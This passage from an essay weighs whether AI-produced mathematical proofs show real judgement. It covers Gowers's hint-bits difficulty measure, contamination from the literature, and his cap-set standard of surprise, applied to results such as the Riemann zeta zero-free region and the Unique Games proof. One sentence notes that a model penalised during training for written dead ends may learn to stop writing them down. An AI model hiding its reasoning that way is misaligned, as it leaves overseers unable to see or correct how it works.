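for whichever hints make the total smallest. The first term is there because an expert could do without a *k*-bit hint by going through all 2ᵏ possible hints of that length. The hints come from an imaginary book in which common pieces of advice, such as "look for a counterexample", have short codes.

The mutilated chessboard illustrates this. The times below are invented and given in minutes, where one minute is the time it takes to read and consider one hint.

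| Hints | *k* (bits) | *t* (minutes) | 2ᵏ + *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Prove that it's impossible | 1 | 300 | 302 |
| Prove that it's impossible, using the colours of the squares | 5 | 5 | 37 |
| An outline of the whole proof | 12 | 1 | 4,097 |

The difficulty is 37. The outline saves the expert a few more minutes, but a searcher would be very unlikely to find such a specific hint by chance. Gowers points out that the formula leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints. If the expert had to spend five minutes on each of the 32 five-bit hints, the search would take up to 160 minutes.

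Gowers also wants to count surprising hints as longer. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit in the book, but an expert who is 95% sure that a conjecture is true would gain about 4.3 bits of information from being told it's false. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

For that problem, Gowers suggests generalising the best known construction as the next hint. Sawin proposed a third hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size, but thought an expert would still have substantial work to do after that. Gowers's impression is that the hints would be fairly short in total. He suspects they would have to be quite a bit longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related problem about the number of different distances among *n* points, because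 that solution used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He calls this wild speculation.

When Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Gowers about the unit distance result on a video call, Gowers misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He could imagine a computer getting lucky with a counterexample, but thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

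The measure could help to separate judgement from trial, because blind trial covers sequences of hints at a predictable rate. Suppose a model has 20 million tokens, the top of the estimated range for October, and needs 1,000 to try each sequence. It can then try 20,000 sequences, enough to cover every sequence of 14 bits. If experts would have needed 40 bits of hints, there are about a trillion sequences, and a model trying 20,000 of them at random would have about a one in 55 million chance of success. A model that succeeded almost certainly had some way of preferring the right ideas.

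That preference might still come from breadth of knowledge. The measure is based on what an expert knows, and a connection that would surprise a specialist in geometry may be routine for a model that has also read the number theory. Nobody has a real hint book, so the bits in these examples are only illustrative.

### Models shielded from the literature

Gowers sees a practical difficulty in testing his argument, because an idea in a model's output that looks like the product of deep thought may come from a mathematician's similar argument in the training text. He suggests experimenting with models that are weaker than the latest ones and partly shielded from the mathematical literature, giving them a carefully designed set of problems, and looking for what the problems they solve have in common.

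A reaction to the October release shows how hard it is to recognise borrowing in a model trained on so much text. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used this trick, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique came from people, but someone or something still had to see that it would help with both problems, and most mathematicians who knew the problems presumably didn't know the trick.

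Epoch AI's benchmark gives every model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, which is realistic because mathematicians use libraries too. A model shielded from the literature might solve fewer problems because it lacked facts rather than judgement. One way round this would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date, then test it on problems that people solved soon afterwards. The model would start with roughly the knowledge that those people had.

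Gowers also suggests penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. This might push it towards a more human way of working. But a model penalised for written detours may learn not to write them down. The penalty also depends on what counts as a dead end. The unit distance model rejected CM fields twice before it used them in the proof. A penalty for returning to a failed idea would have discouraged the behaviour that led to the result.

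### The cap-set test

Gowers says he would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. The problem is to find how many points a set can contain if no three of them lie on a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. The card game Set is the four-dimensional case. Its 81 cards are the points, and the largest collection without a winning triple has 20 cards. In 1,000 dimensions, the bounds known before 2016 allowed such a collection to contain roughly a thousandth of all the points. The new bound allows less than one point in 10³⁶.

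Gowers was impressed that the result improved enormously on the earlier bounds, that the method was completely unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that many people then explored what else it could do. He adds that such a method should seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

Several results since August have surpassed earlier ones. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Until then, mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver at the edge of the region where the real part is between 0 and 1. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, Tim Santens says that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". The result was more surprising than the method. Leech and colleagues report that the proof contains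 a new sieve (a technique for counting the numbers left after removing those with certain factors), but that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Another October paper takes a more unexpected route to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had settled the version for whole-number solutions in 1970. The natural plan was to extend that result by using a certain kind of formula to describe the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need the formula, although it relies on two other new results from the same release. One would expect a searcher with good judgement to drop a plan that had held people up for decades, but the model might also have found this approach by trying a hundred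 others.

The Unique Games proof may have the strongest claim to a new method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. That would be close to what Gowers asked for. It will take longer to find out whether other people can use the construction elsewhere. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them.

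The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the results and the hardest to assess in this way, because a method can't seem natural in hindsight to people who haven't yet understood it. A few days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something which gives people no insight shouldn't count as a proof. The cap-set test doesn't require redefining proof in this way. The theorem is proved, and how its proof compares with the cap-set solution remains open.

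No result clearly meets the whole standard yet. Several eclipse earlier results, as it requires, and the Unique Games proof may also meet the requirement about method. None has had time to show the kind of influence the cap-set method had within months. Since the standard is Gowers's own surprise, only he can say for certain whether a proof has met it. A failure to meet it would also prove little about pruning, because a model with excellent judgement about which approaches to pursue might still reach most of its results by familiar methods.

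People may have to rework a proof before it can pass. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, distinguishes a theorem's "right proof" from its "first proof", and considers finding the right one the most valuable part of the process. If a model finds the first proof and mathematicians then turn it into one that seems beautiful and natural, it will be hard to tell how much of the surprising idea came from the model.
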